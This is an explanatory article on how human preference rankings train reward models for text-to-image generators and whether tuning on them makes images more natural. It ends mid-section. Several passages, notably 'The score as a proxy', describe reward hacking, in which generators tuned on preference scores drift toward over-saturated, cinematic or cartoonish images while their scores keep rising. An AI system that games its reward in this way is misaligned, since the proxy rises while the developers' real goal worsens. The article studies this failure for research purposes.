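# Do Reward Models Trained on Human Rankings Make Generated Images More Natural?

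## What is trained, and what does "more natural" mean?

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, the prompt. Developers usually train it first on a huge collection of captioned images, then adjust it using people's preferences. In this second phase, people compare several images made for the same prompt and mark the ones they prefer. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and gives each image a score. The developers then tune the text-to-image model, also called the generator, so that its images get higher scores. People may well like the new images more, but that does not show that the images are more natural, meaning closer to real photographs and freer of visible faults.

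*RealGen* (Ye, Zhu et al., 2025) notes that a candid photograph can be highly realistic and still get a low preference score because it lacks aesthetic appeal. Suppose a rater compares two images generated from the prompt "a woman waiting at a bus stop". In one, the woman has flawless skin and an unnaturally red coat, and the light is golden. In the other, she is squinting, her hair is flat from the rain and a stranger's elbow is in the frame. A rater who judges by looks may well choose the first, though nobody would take it for a snapshot. *RealGen* also criticizes the "overly smooth skin" in images from otherwise strong generators.

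### How noise becomes a picture

Most current generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. Both learn to undo noise. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, an account of how Alibaba's Qwen team tuned its image model, set out the flow version. Take a training image $x_0$ and random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mix them in a proportion $t$ between 0 and 1:

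$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is the clean image, and at $t=1$ it is pure noise. The straight line from image to noise has the direction $\epsilon - x_0$, known as the velocity. The network $v_\theta$ receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and the caption $c$, and training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to bring down the average squared error of its guess:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - (\epsilon - x_0)\rVert^2$$

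To make a new picture, a program draws random noise, runs the network to get a velocity, moves the noise a small step opposite to that velocity, and repeats until $t$ reaches 0. The user's prompt now takes the place of the caption, so the same noise can become a lighthouse or a doctor, depending on the prompt. Older diffusion models predict the noise rather than the velocity, but they also go from noise to image step by step. FLUX.2-dev, an open-weight generator, takes 50 steps by default. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tuned it on votes from Arena, a website where people compare the outputs of AI models without knowing which model made which.

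Nothing in the training loss refers to anatomy, taste or the user's wishes. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026), such objectives work for low-level fidelity but give limited supervision over semantic coherence and aesthetics. This may be because an obvious mistake can occupy very little of the picture. Many generators work on a compressed grid instead of pixels. Tencent's open model shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of 16, according to *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), so a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels becomes 64 by 64 cells, or 4,096 in all. A finger on a full-length figure touches only a few of those cells, so a sixth finger adds very little to the average error, though a viewer may notice it first.

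The training data also cause faults. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) attributes some to noisy pretraining data and to the mismatch between those data and the prompts that users type. It lists wrong numbers of objects, wrong relations between them, distorted or duplicated limbs, and styles far from mainstream taste. Better training on the same data would fix only some of these faults, because a network that reached the lowest possible loss would still reproduce the distribution of its training images, and a collection from the web includes advertisements, computer renders and drawings as well as photographs.

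### Three stages, and who uses them

In 2023, ImageReward combined human rankings, a reward model and generator tuning in one system, and this sequence has since become routine. *DreamLite* (2026), which presents a small on-device generator, describes learned reward models as common practice for improving aesthetics and prompt match while reducing artifacts. A developer can also use a reward model without tuning the generator, by generating several images for a prompt and returning the one with the highest score, as *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) explains. This method, called best-of-N, is a useful comparison because it can only pick from what the generator already produces.

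Developers who publish their methods use human judgments in different ways. Ban and colleagues trained their reward model on about 5 million votes between images from more than 100 generators, then used it with automatic checklists to tune two generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4. Tencent began with direct preference optimization, which trains the generator on preference pairs without a separate reward model, then used reinforcement learning with its own reward models. Its last steps aim at realism, and it lists oversaturation, incoherent lighting and poor skin texture as common faults of AI images. Xu and colleagues on the Qwen team compared a reward model trained on pairs with one trained on absolute marks from 1 to 5, preferred the pictures that came from using the second, and used marks instead of rankings in the final system. They support that choice with side-by-side sample images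 but don't report how often viewers agreed.

It is harder to tell whether closed systems are trained on human rankings. Before releasing version 8 of its generator, Midjourney asked users in *V8 Rating Party!* to compare pairs of images and select the one "you think is more beautiful". It asked the same question in a later round, *V8 Rating Party*. The ratings were meant to help its system learn what the community wants, but Midjourney did not publish the training method. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* mentions training data from users and human trainers and warns of the model's "heightened realism", but does not disclose whether rankings or a reward model contributed to that realism. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) gives results from side-by-side human comparisons, but these evaluate the finished model. It lists reinforcement learning from human and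 critic feedback only among its safety measures. The realism of OpenAI's or Google's images is therefore not evidence that either company used preference tuning.

Claims about realism can rest on visual inspection, even when the method is public. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) reports notable improvements in the tuned model's texture fidelity and overall realism, based on qualitative evaluation. Testing such a claim requires a definition of realism.

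### Three senses of "natural"

*Perceived realism* is how far people take an image for a real photograph. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, thought it too subjective to ask people whether a picture looks real, so they measured how accurately participants labelled images as real or AI-generated. The more often participants mistook a generated image for a real one, the more photorealistic it counted as. In the main experiment, with 149 photographs and 450 images from 2024 generators, participants recognised the generated images 76% of the time. The researchers had chosen those 450 from more than 3,000 as the hardest to spot, so the figure would probably be higher for ordinary output.

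The result of such a test depends heavily on the images and the viewers. For portraits alone, *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 54%, barely above chance. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports about 85% for people, with 80.4% on pictures from ChatGPT-4o and 88.9% on those from Google's Imagen 3. The second study also gave participants a checklist of cues that included unrealistically perfect lighting and idealized appearance. A viewer who relies on such cues would take the golden light at the bus stop as a sign that the picture is AI-generated.

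*Structural soundness* is the absence of visible faults in anatomy, objects and physics: hands have the right number of fingers, straps end somewhere, and shadows match the position of the sun. Kamali and colleagues sort these faults into anatomical implausibilities, functional implausibilities and violations of physics. They class waxy skin, gloss and a cinematic look separately, as stylistic artifacts. A portrait with faultless anatomy and plastic skin is therefore structurally sound but unconvincing as a photograph. An image can also have structural faults and still pass as a photograph to some viewers. When the same researchers annotated the 218 generated images that viewers had correctly identified less than 80% of the time, they found anatomical faults in nearly a third and functional faults in nearly a third. Viewers can also mistake real photographs for fakes, and they identified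 one of the real pictures correctly only 28% of the time.

*Distributional match* is how closely a whole set of generated images resembles real photographs in its spread of subjects, faces, framing, light and everything else. If a generator were given the prompt "a person in an office" a hundred times and always showed the same slim thirty-year-old beside the same window, each picture could pass for a photograph and contain no fault, but the set would look nothing like a hundred photographs of people in offices. A varied set of a thousand images could match real photographs closely on average even if three of them had an obvious fault, such as a six-fingered hand.

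The usual measure of distributional match is FID, the Fréchet inception distance, which compares summary statistics of image features between a generated set and a real one. Lower scores mean a closer match. In the ImageReward paper, Xu and colleagues ranked six generators by human preference and by FID, and the two rankings were almost uncorrelated (rank correlation 0.09). Openjourney came first with people but fifth on FID, while DALL-E 2 came first on FID and third with people. The researchers did the human ranking themselves, using the best of ten outputs per prompt, whereas FID was computed on a different set of prompts and low-resolution images. With these differences and only six models, the result doesn't show how far the two measures disagree in general, but it is a reason not to treat one as a substitute for the other.

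Beauty and prompt match are separate from all of these. A sharp, ordinary photograph of a cat is natural but doesn't match the prompt "a dog". Beauty is harder to separate from realism because developers often combine the two in one score. The Qwen team's reward for portraits covers facial attractiveness, the realism of skin and hair, and errors such as wrong finger counts, so a reader cannot tell from a higher score which of them improved.

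Naturalness is also sometimes the wrong goal. Ban and colleagues give the example of a prompt for a storybook illustration in the style of Elsa Beskow. The base model, FLUX.2-dev, drew one, but the tuned model drifted toward a photograph. This drift was one of two recurring patterns the team found when it audited 205 failures of its best early checkpoint. The images drifted toward cinematic photorealism, which looks quite different from a snapshot. A tuned generator's images can therefore look more photographic, violate the prompt, and still lack what the bus-stop picture lacked. For a cartoon, perceived realism no longer applies as a standard, and structural soundness has to be judged differently, since many cartoon hands have four fingers by convention.

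### The score as a proxy

A preference score is a proxy, a quantity developers can compute and use in place of one they care about but cannot compute. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as optimizing an imperfect proxy in a way that worsens performance on the true objective. In the paper's experiments, a generator tuned on HPS, a common preference score, produced vivid, over-saturated pictures. When Ban and colleagues tuned FLUX.2-dev on a preference score alone, the score kept rising while image quality levelled off and then declined.

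What counts as hacking depends on the objective. If raters like smooth skin and the reward model has learned this correctly, a generator that smooths every face gives raters what they want but fails to make natural portraits. That failure comes from the raters' preference, not from an error in the reward model. But Ban and colleagues found that some reward models also encourage garbled lettering in pictures whose prompts asked for no text. Raters are unlikely to want this, so here the score probably fails to predict their preference.

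For the method to yield natural images, raters must pick the more natural image more often than not, at least when the prompt calls for a photograph. Their choice depends a good deal on their instructions. The Qwen team's annotators had to judge pairs by prompt match first, then structural distortion, texture, and aesthetic appeal, in that order. Under that rule, a rater should reject a beautiful portrait that shows a hand with six fingers, while someone answering Midjourney's question has no particular reason to reject it.

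The reward model must then predict the raters' judgments on images they never saw, including the unfamiliar ones that the generator starts to produce as tuning changes it. Hong and colleagues tested several reward models on 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one that contained visible artifacts. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, or 53%. Accuracy that close to chance gives a generator almost no consistent training signal for fixing flaws such as malformed hands.

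Finally, tuning has to raise the score by making images more natural, but stronger colour or a prettier face may raise it more easily. Distributional match is even harder to achieve, because a reward model scores one image at a time. The average score is highest when the generator always returns its top-scoring image for a given request, so even a flawless measure of realism would not reward variety. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which penalises moving away from the base model and helps keep the outputs varied. But it preserves the base model's variety, which was learned from advertisements and drawings as well as photographs.

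## How do human rankings become a score?

Developers need a reward model because tuning requires a score for every image the generator produces during the process, far more than people could look at. ImageReward is a useful detailed example because Xu and colleagues published the full instructions for their raters. They selected 10,000 prompts covering a wide range of subjects from DiffusionDB, a public collection of 1.8 million prompts from real users. Each prompt came with 4 to 9 generated images. Over two months, annotators from a labelling company produced valid rankings for 8,878 prompts, which yielded 136,892 pairs of images.

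### What the raters did

An annotator first categorized the prompt and flagged it if it was unclear or offensive. The annotator then rated each image from 1 to 7 for prompt match, fidelity and overall quality, and ticked boxes for problems such as malformed bodies. Finally, the annotator dragged the images into five slots from best to worst, with at most two images per slot. The software rejected any ranking that contradicted the ratings.

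The guidelines define fidelity as being "true to the shape and characteristics of the object". For example, Spider-Man should have two legs, a unicorn should have one horn, and people should eat noodles with utensils rather than their hands. This is close to structural soundness, but the marking scale also includes beauty. The top mark is for "No image errors, beautiful and coordinated pictures". The middle mark is for obvious but harmless mistakes, such as a car with detached tyres in an otherwise coherent picture. A dull but faultless snapshot has no clear place on this scale. The guidelines also have no criterion for whether an image could pass for a photograph, which would have been an odd test for many prompts, since 27% of them were in the category "Arts".

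When the criteria conflicted, fidelity and harmlessness usually took priority over prompt match. Annotators could reverse that order if one image matched the text clearly better and was only slightly worse on the other criteria, provided it showed no errors in bodies. Repetition, such as a horse's hindquarters with a second body attached, was treated as less serious than other fidelity errors. For borderline cases, the guidelines included a question: "Which generated images would you prefer to receive from AI painters?"

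These rules gave significant weight to correct anatomy, and the annotators often had reason to apply them, since they reported body problems in 21% of the images. But the reward model learned only from the rankings. A ranking shows which image was preferred, but not whether the reason was a hand, the lighting or a missing object.

### From a ranking to a loss

The reward model takes a prompt $T$ and an image $x$ and returns a number $r(T,x)$. To learn from choices, it needs a rule that turns two such numbers into a probability. ImageReward uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. The chance that image $i$ beats image $j$ is

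$$P(i \succ j \mid T) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $e^{r_i}$ gives the second. The function $\sigma$, called the sigmoid, turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1, and equal scores give exactly one half. Training looks for the parameters under which the raters' actual choices are as probable as possible. Taking the logarithm of those probabilities and reversing the sign gives a quantity to minimise:

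$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})$$

Suppose a rater ranks four images A, B, C and D from best to worst, and the network currently gives them 0.6, 0.3, −1.4 and −2.0. Four images make six pairs:

| Pair | Score difference | Predicted chance that the rater's choice wins | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.3 | 57% | 0.55 |
| A over C | 2.0 | 88% | 0.13 |
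| A over D | 2.6 | 93% | 0.07 |
| B over C | 1.7 | 85% | 0.17 |
| B over D | 2.3 | 91% | 0.10 |
| C over D | 0.6 | 65% | 0.44 |

The average loss is 0.24, compared with 0.69 for a network that gives every image the same score. The network already has the order right, but training still pushes the scores of A and B apart, because raising the predicted chance above 57% would lower the loss. The size of the push on a pair's score difference is one minus the predicted chance, so it is about six times as strong for A and B as for A and D. If the rater had preferred B to A, the loss for that pair would have been 0.85, and training would have raised B's score relative to A's.

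The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to all four scores would leave every entry in the table the same, and adding a different constant for each prompt would not change the loss. A score of 0.6 therefore has no fixed meaning such as "fairly natural". Even if all four images showed a woman with six fingers, the best of them would still get the highest score.

The network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so in practice its scores for different prompts are not arbitrary, and researchers do average them. But training does not test whether scores for different prompts are comparable. Xu and colleagues found that the generator Openjourney averaged 0.26 on prompts from real users and −0.05 on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Openjourney may have made worse images for the COCO captions, or the reward model may give images for such captions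 lower scores even when they are equally good.

The difference between two scores reflects how many people would choose one image over the other, not how serious the flaws are. If 80% of raters prefer A to B, the best-fitting difference is the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2, about 1.4, whether B has a slightly dull sky or a missing arm. A small flaw that everybody dislikes can therefore produce a larger difference than a serious one that half the raters overlook.

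PickScore and HPSv2 use a loss that is written differently. It turns the two scores into a pair of probabilities and penalises the distance between those probabilities and the rater's choice. The supplement to *HPSv3* shows that this reduces to the same formula when the rater prefers one image. PickScore also trains on ties, with a target of one half for each image, which pulls the two scores together.

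### What 65% agreement allows

ImageReward starts from BLIP, a network already trained to relate images to text. BLIP combines features of the image and the prompt, and a small added network turns them into the score. The model quickly memorised its training data, so Xu and colleagues kept 70% of BLIP's layers fixed. On 6,399 new pairs from 466 prompts, ImageReward chose the same image as the rater 65.1% of the time. BLIP without this training scored 57.8%, and random guessing would give 50%. Increasing the number of training prompts from 1,000 to 8,000 raised accuracy only from 63.1% to 65.1%.

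People did about as well at predicting each other. On a separate set of 778 pairs from 40 prompts, two annotators agreed 65.3% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 71.2% of the time. More accurate predictions than the model's may still be possible.

Suppose a share $q$ of all raters prefers A to B. Two raters picked at random then agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$. If $q$ is the same for every pair, 65.3% agreement means that $q$ is about 0.78, so a model that always chose the majority's favourite would match a random rater 78% of the time. If the raters are instead unanimous on 31% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, agreement is still 65.3%, but no model could match a random rater more often than that. The highest accuracy a model could reach in predicting a single rater therefore lies between 65% and 78%, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the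 pairs.

The data for HPSv2 fit this reasoning. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) had ten people rank each group of test images. Two raters agreed on 78.1% of pairs, which puts the ceiling between 78% and 87%. One rater matched the averaged ranking 85.0% of the time, and HPSv2 reached 83.3%, so the model exceeded the agreement between two raters without exceeding any real limit. ImageReward's annotators matched the majority choice only 53.9% of the time, which is harder to explain because a majority should be easier to match than one other person.

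The word "superhuman", which *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) uses for PickScore, calls for similar caution. The model predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy and human experts reached 68.0%, a difference of about a dozen of the 500 test comparisons. The "experts" were friends and colleagues of the researchers, guessing what somebody else had wanted from a short prompt. The scoring gave half a point for some ties, so random guessing would reach 56.8%.

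People sometimes rank images differently because they are careless or because two images are equally good. They also differ in taste, and a single score can only average those differences. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) instead fits a separate reward for each of the 631 most active Pick-a-Pic users and tests it on 50 held-out pairs per user. If these rewards predict people's choices better than a shared score does, some of the disagreement that looks like noise comes from differences in taste.

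These ceilings measure agreement about preference, not naturalness. Two people can disagree about which portrait they like and still agree that one portrait shows a hand with six fingers, so asking directly about faults might produce much higher agreement. A model that reaches the ceiling has also not necessarily learned to detect faults, since it could get to 65% largely through colour, composition and prompt match.

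Accuracy on pairs also understates how well a model handles large differences. Xu and colleagues had annotators choose the best of eight images for 371 prompts. ImageReward ranked that image first 39.6% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance, and in its top four 90.8% of the time.

### Different questions, different scores

The best-known reward models differ in who made the choices and what the instructions were:

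| Reward model | Who chose | What they judged | Choices | Starting network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Hired annotators | Prompt match, fidelity, harmlessness | 136,892 | BLIP |
| PickScore | App users, for their own prompts | Personal preference | 583,747 | CLIP |
| HPSv2 | Contractors | Aesthetic appeal, with prompt match and image quality | 798,090 | CLIP |
| MPS | Hired annotators | Aesthetics, prompt match, detail and overall preference, separately | 918,315 | CLIP |
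| HPSv3 | 9 to 19 annotators per pair | Detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities together | 1.17 million | Qwen2-VL |

CLIP, like BLIP, links images with text. It turns each into a list of numbers and measures how similar the two lists are. PickScore and HPSv2 keep this design, and training adjusts the models so that the preferred image matches the prompt more closely.

PickScore's data come from an app in which users typed a prompt, saw two images, and chose one or declared a tie. A new image then replaced the rejected one. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports that the instruction was "Click the image you personally prefer". Users knew what they wanted from the prompt, which no hired rater can know, but they were not told to look for faults. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chooses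 more attractive images than plain CLIP does, sometimes even when those images follow the prompt less closely.

Under the HPSv2 guidelines, raters rank images "from the perspectives of universal and personal aesthetic appeal", considering mainly prompt match and image quality. The advice on conflicts between these two mentions severe distortion and blur. In the training set, one person ranked each group of four images. Wu and colleagues describe their raters as average people without special training in art. They had ChatGPT rewrite the DiffusionDB prompts because many contained contradictory style words. One included both "renaissance oil painting" and "realism", so a rater could not sensibly judge how well an image matched it.

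MPS is the only one of the five whose raters made a separate choice for each of four questions. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes MPS as a single network that gives a different score for each question. For example, to score detail, it hides the prompt words unrelated to detail and compares the image with the remaining words. This separates beauty from prompt match, but none of the four questions concerns realism or faults. "Detail quantity" comes closest, but an AI image can easily have more detail than a photograph.

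In its short instruction, HPSv3 tells raters to consider more than the match between text and image, and lists qualities such as "artistry" and "aesthetics". Its fuller protocol has three criteria: prompt match, aesthetic quality and overall coherence. Coherence includes the "naturalness of the scene depicted", so HPSv3's raters did have to consider naturalness, but their single choice combined it with prompt match and aesthetic quality.

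Wording can matter even when the images stay the same, and Mannering and colleagues found that it affects how people rank faces.

An overall rating does contain some information about faults. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson asked more than 40 AI researchers to rate pairs of images overall and on six specific qualities. The overall rating correlated strongly with aesthetics, anatomy and artifacts. Of the six qualities, only the presence of the requested objects correlated weakly with it. Since these qualities often go together, a network can learn to predict the overall rating from aesthetics and give little weight to errors in hands.

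### A larger network and real photographs

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) changed both the network and the data. It replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model that can answer questions about pictures. It also added 57,759 photographs to the training images to serve as an upper limit of quality. A vision-language model wrote a caption for each photograph, and several generators drew images from the captions, so raters could compare a photograph with generated versions of the same scene.

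The photographs are atypical because the team collected about 5 million images from the web, scored them with an aesthetic model, and kept only the top 10% in each category. The team had retrained the aesthetic model because the public version favoured oil paintings. A snapshot of a woman squinting at a bus stop would have had little chance of being selected. When these photographs rank above generated images, the reward model may learn what distinguishes the two, but it may equally learn what professional photography looks like.

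HPSv2 had already included about 28,000 COCO photographs, which are much more ordinary. Raters agreed with each other on only 65.8% of comparisons between a COCO photograph and an image from Stable Diffusion 2.0, and on 67.3% when the generated image came from DALL-E 2. If they had always chosen the photograph, they would have agreed every time, so they evidently sometimes preferred the generated image.

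HPSv3 also treats uncertain labels differently. It predicts a bell curve of scores for each image instead of a single score, and averages the Bradley-Terry probability over both images' curves. A wide curve moves the prediction closer to 50%, so a pair that the rater got wrong distorts training less. Of the newly annotated pairs, HPSv3 keeps only those with at least 95% confidence among the raters. This gives cleaner labels but removes the close calls, where one image may be only slightly more natural than the other.

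Ma and colleagues tested these changes one at a time on HPSv3's own test set. With the ordinary loss, accuracy rose from 63.5% with CLIP as the starting network to 76.3% with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL. The bell curves added only 0.6 points. When the same large network was trained on data from only one of ImageReward, Pick-a-Pic or HPSv2, its accuracy was between 63.4% and 66.6%. The improvement therefore needed both the larger network and the new data. Part of it may come from the test set having the same origin as the new training data. On ImageReward's test pairs, HPSv3 scored 66.8%, slightly below the older MPS at 67.5%.

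HPSv3 was trained entirely on images shrunk to 448 by 448 pixels, less than half the width and height of a typical 1024-pixel output. Shrinking may erase pores, film grain and fine hair, which may limit what the model can learn about realism.

### How accurate are current reward models?

Older test sets mostly contain images from older generators. Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, used newer ones, including GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. They collected 1,000 text-to-image pairs, and three professional annotators compared the images in each. Every reward model did much worse than on the test set from its own project:

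| Reward model | Accuracy on its own test set | Accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 54.0% |
| HPSv2 | 83.3% | 54.7% |
| PickScore | 70.5% | 58.6% |
| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 60.2% |

Hu and colleagues suggest that the models cope badly with images from today's generators because they learned from images made by much weaker ones. The choice of pairs also contributes. Before people saw any images, nine AI judges compared each pair, and the team removed the easy cases by discarding pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Accuracy depends on the pairs in other tests too. ImageReward reached 74.0% on HPSv2's test set, well above its result on its own test set.

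Annotators agreed on 95.3% of the text-to-image pairs, but only after the team had dropped about half of the pairs because of large disagreements, near-ties or split votes. The gap between 95% and 60% therefore shows that the reward models miss many differences that people see clearly, but the 95% figure doesn't apply to all the images a generator might produce.

General-purpose AI models have recently overtaken these specialised ones. Given a written rubric, GPT-5 reached 70.5% and Gemini 3 Pro 74.4%, the best result in the test. Earlier, Parthasarathy and colleagues had found that PickScore and GPT-4o matched people's overall ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.50 and 0.46. On the new benchmark, GPT-4o reached only 60.3%, within a fraction of a point of HPSv3.

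Reward models that write out their reasons have closed part of the gap. In *RationalRewards*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed a large vision-language model the human choice and had it explain why. They then hid the choice and kept only the explanations from which the large model could recover it, about 72% of them. A smaller, 8-billion-parameter model learned to write such explanations without seeing the choice. It scored 64.2% on the same benchmark, while a version that only copied the large model's judgments scored 57.4%. RationalRewards also gives separate marks from 1 to 4, including one for physical and visual quality. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, these marks refer to a written scale, so a low mark can mean that an image is faulty even when every alternative is worse.

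Pairs in which both images come from the same generator matter most for tuning, because tuning compares a generator's outputs with one another. They are also the hardest for models to judge. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of pairs from different generators but on only 70.4% of pairs from the same generator. For Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, the figures were 71.0% and 59.1%.

An imperfect judge can still be useful. When GPT-5 picked the best of eight images from FLUX, the generator's score on GenAI-Bench, a separate benchmark, rose from 73% to 79%. Among the judges that Hu and colleagues tried, those that were more accurate on the study's pairs tended to produce larger gains. But the study's raters looked at composition, spatial relations, lettering and adherence to complicated instructions, so a judge could score higher on those pairs by counting objects more reliably, without getting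 better at noticing a badly drawn hand.

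## How does the score change the generator?

Tuning changes the generator's parameters to raise the scores of the pictures it produces. If the reward model is a neural network, a program can calculate how the score responds to each pixel and trace that response back to the generator's parameters. Alternatively, the program can use only the score itself, generating several pictures and making the steps that led to the higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers can also skip the reward model and train the generator directly on preference pairs. These methods differ in how much computation they need and how fast they raise the score. But several of them have the same target distribution of images, and its exact formula shows when preference tuning would reproduce the distribution of real photographs.

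### Tracing the score back through the picture

The score depends on the picture $x_0$, and the picture depends on the generator's parameters $\theta$. The chain rule of calculus links the two:

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\cdot\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}$$

The first factor describes which changes to the pixels would raise the score, and the second describes how the parameters affect the pixels. Programs compute the product by backpropagation, which works backwards from the score. Generating a picture takes dozens of denoising steps, each of which runs the whole network, so backpropagating through all of them takes a lot of memory.

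Reward feedback learning, or ReFL, which Xu and colleagues published together with ImageReward, goes back through only one step. To choose it, the team let the generator guess the finished picture at each of 40 steps and scored the guesses. Up to step 15, all the guesses scored low. Between steps 15 and 30, some good ones began to stand out, and after step 30 the scores generally separated the better pictures from the worse ones. ReFL therefore uses a late step. One round of training goes as follows:

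1. Update the generator with its original training loss on a batch of captioned images.
2. Take a prompt, draw random noise, and pick one of the last ten steps at random.
3. Denoise up to that step without keeping the information needed for backpropagation.
4. Run the chosen step with that information, and jump from its result straight to a guess of the finished picture.
5. Score the guess, convert the score into a loss, and update the parameters.

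The two losses together are

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\phi\big(r(c, g_\theta(c))\big)$$

where $g_\theta(c)$ is the guessed picture for prompt $c$, the function $\phi$ converts the score into a loss, and $\lambda$ is 0.001. Xu and colleagues picked the step at random because training was very unstable, and the results bad, when they used only the last one.

The original training loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}$, which uses half of each batch of 128, is meant to prevent overfitting to the reward. How well it protects naturalness depends on the captioned images. Xu and colleagues took 625,000 from the web collection LAION-5B, selected by aesthetic score, so the loss that keeps the generator near its training data also pulls it toward attractive pictures. People preferred the tuned model to its base model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, in 58.8% of comparisons, but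 they ranked the images under ImageReward's rules, which cover more than realism.

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduces a closely related method called DRaFT. It finishes the picture before scoring it, then backpropagates through all 50 steps or only the last $K$. Backpropagating through more steps made the results worse because the gradients exploded, and a single step gave the most improvement for the computing time. A variant adds fresh noise to the finished picture and repeats the last step a couple of times, then combines the gradients. With two repeats, it learned about twice as fast for roughly 10% more computation.

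Using only the last step, DRaFT slightly outscored ReFL on HPSv2, although Xu and colleagues had found that choice unworkable. The two set-ups differ in several ways. DRaFT uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, and it has no captioned-image loss. The instability in the ReFL experiments may therefore have come from something other than the choice of step.

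Training through the last step also changes the earlier steps, because the same network runs every step. Clark and colleagues tested this by switching on the added parameters for only part of the process, and found that the parameters also mattered early on, when much of the picture is still undecided. Multiplying the added parameters by a number below 1 moves the generator partway back to its base model. The researchers preferred this to a KL penalty or early stopping for limiting excessive tuning.

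This route pushes the generator toward whatever raises the score, even features people would ignore. In one experiment, Clark and colleagues tuned a generator so that an image classifier would label its pictures of mice as cats. The generator kept the shape of the mouse and gave it cat-like texture. If a reward model associates a certain skin texture with winning pictures, the same calculation will push faces toward that texture. When the team used HPSv2 as the reward on prompts naming 45 common animals, the images became "more colorful but less photorealistic", and the style carried over to subjects outside the training prompts.

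### Making successful steps more likely

Two groups independently proposed a method that needs only the scorer's output. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version called DDPO, and *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. Both treat denoising as a series of decisions with one reward at the end.

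The method relies on a sampler that makes a random choice at each step. The network proposes an average result $\mu_\theta$, and the sampler adds a little Gaussian noise of known size $\sigma_t$. The program can then calculate how probable the step it took was:

$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c) = -\frac{\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}$$

The direction that raises the expected score is

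$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_0,c)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big]$$

If the sampler produces a picture that scores 2, the update moves the network's proposals toward the steps that made it, while a score of −2 moves them away. Over many pictures, steps that tend to lead to high scores become more common. Since the formula uses only the value of $r$, the reward can be anything that yields a number, including file size or a rating from another AI model.

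That freedom makes training slower, because a single number doesn't show which part of a picture earned it. DRaFT raised scores from an aesthetic predictor more than 200 times as fast as DDPO did. To get more use out of each picture, DDPO can make several updates from the same batch. It then corrects for changes in the generator since the pictures were made, and limits how much that correction can affect each update.

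Black and colleagues tried DDPO with an aesthetic predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings, in which the highest-rated images were mostly artworks. A generator that had made naturalistic pictures of animals began making artistic drawings. The team then rewarded pictures for matching prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". A vision-language model described each picture, and the reward measured how similar the description was to the prompt. The pictures followed the prompts much better, but nearly all became more cartoon-like or artistic, although the reward did not specify a style. The researchers suggest that the original training images may show such scenes mostly as cartoons, or that the vision-language model may recognise simple drawings more easily.

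DDPO maximises only the score. Fan and colleagues warned that this can overfit the generator to the reward and waste what it had already learned, so DPOK also penalises the generator for departing from its base model. The penalty adds up the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the two models at each step. Fan and colleagues proved that this sum is at least as large as the divergence between the models' finished pictures. They used the sum because computing the divergence between finished pictures would require summing over every path from noise to each picture. At each step, the divergence comes down to the squared distance between the averages that the two models propose.

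### Comparing pictures within a group

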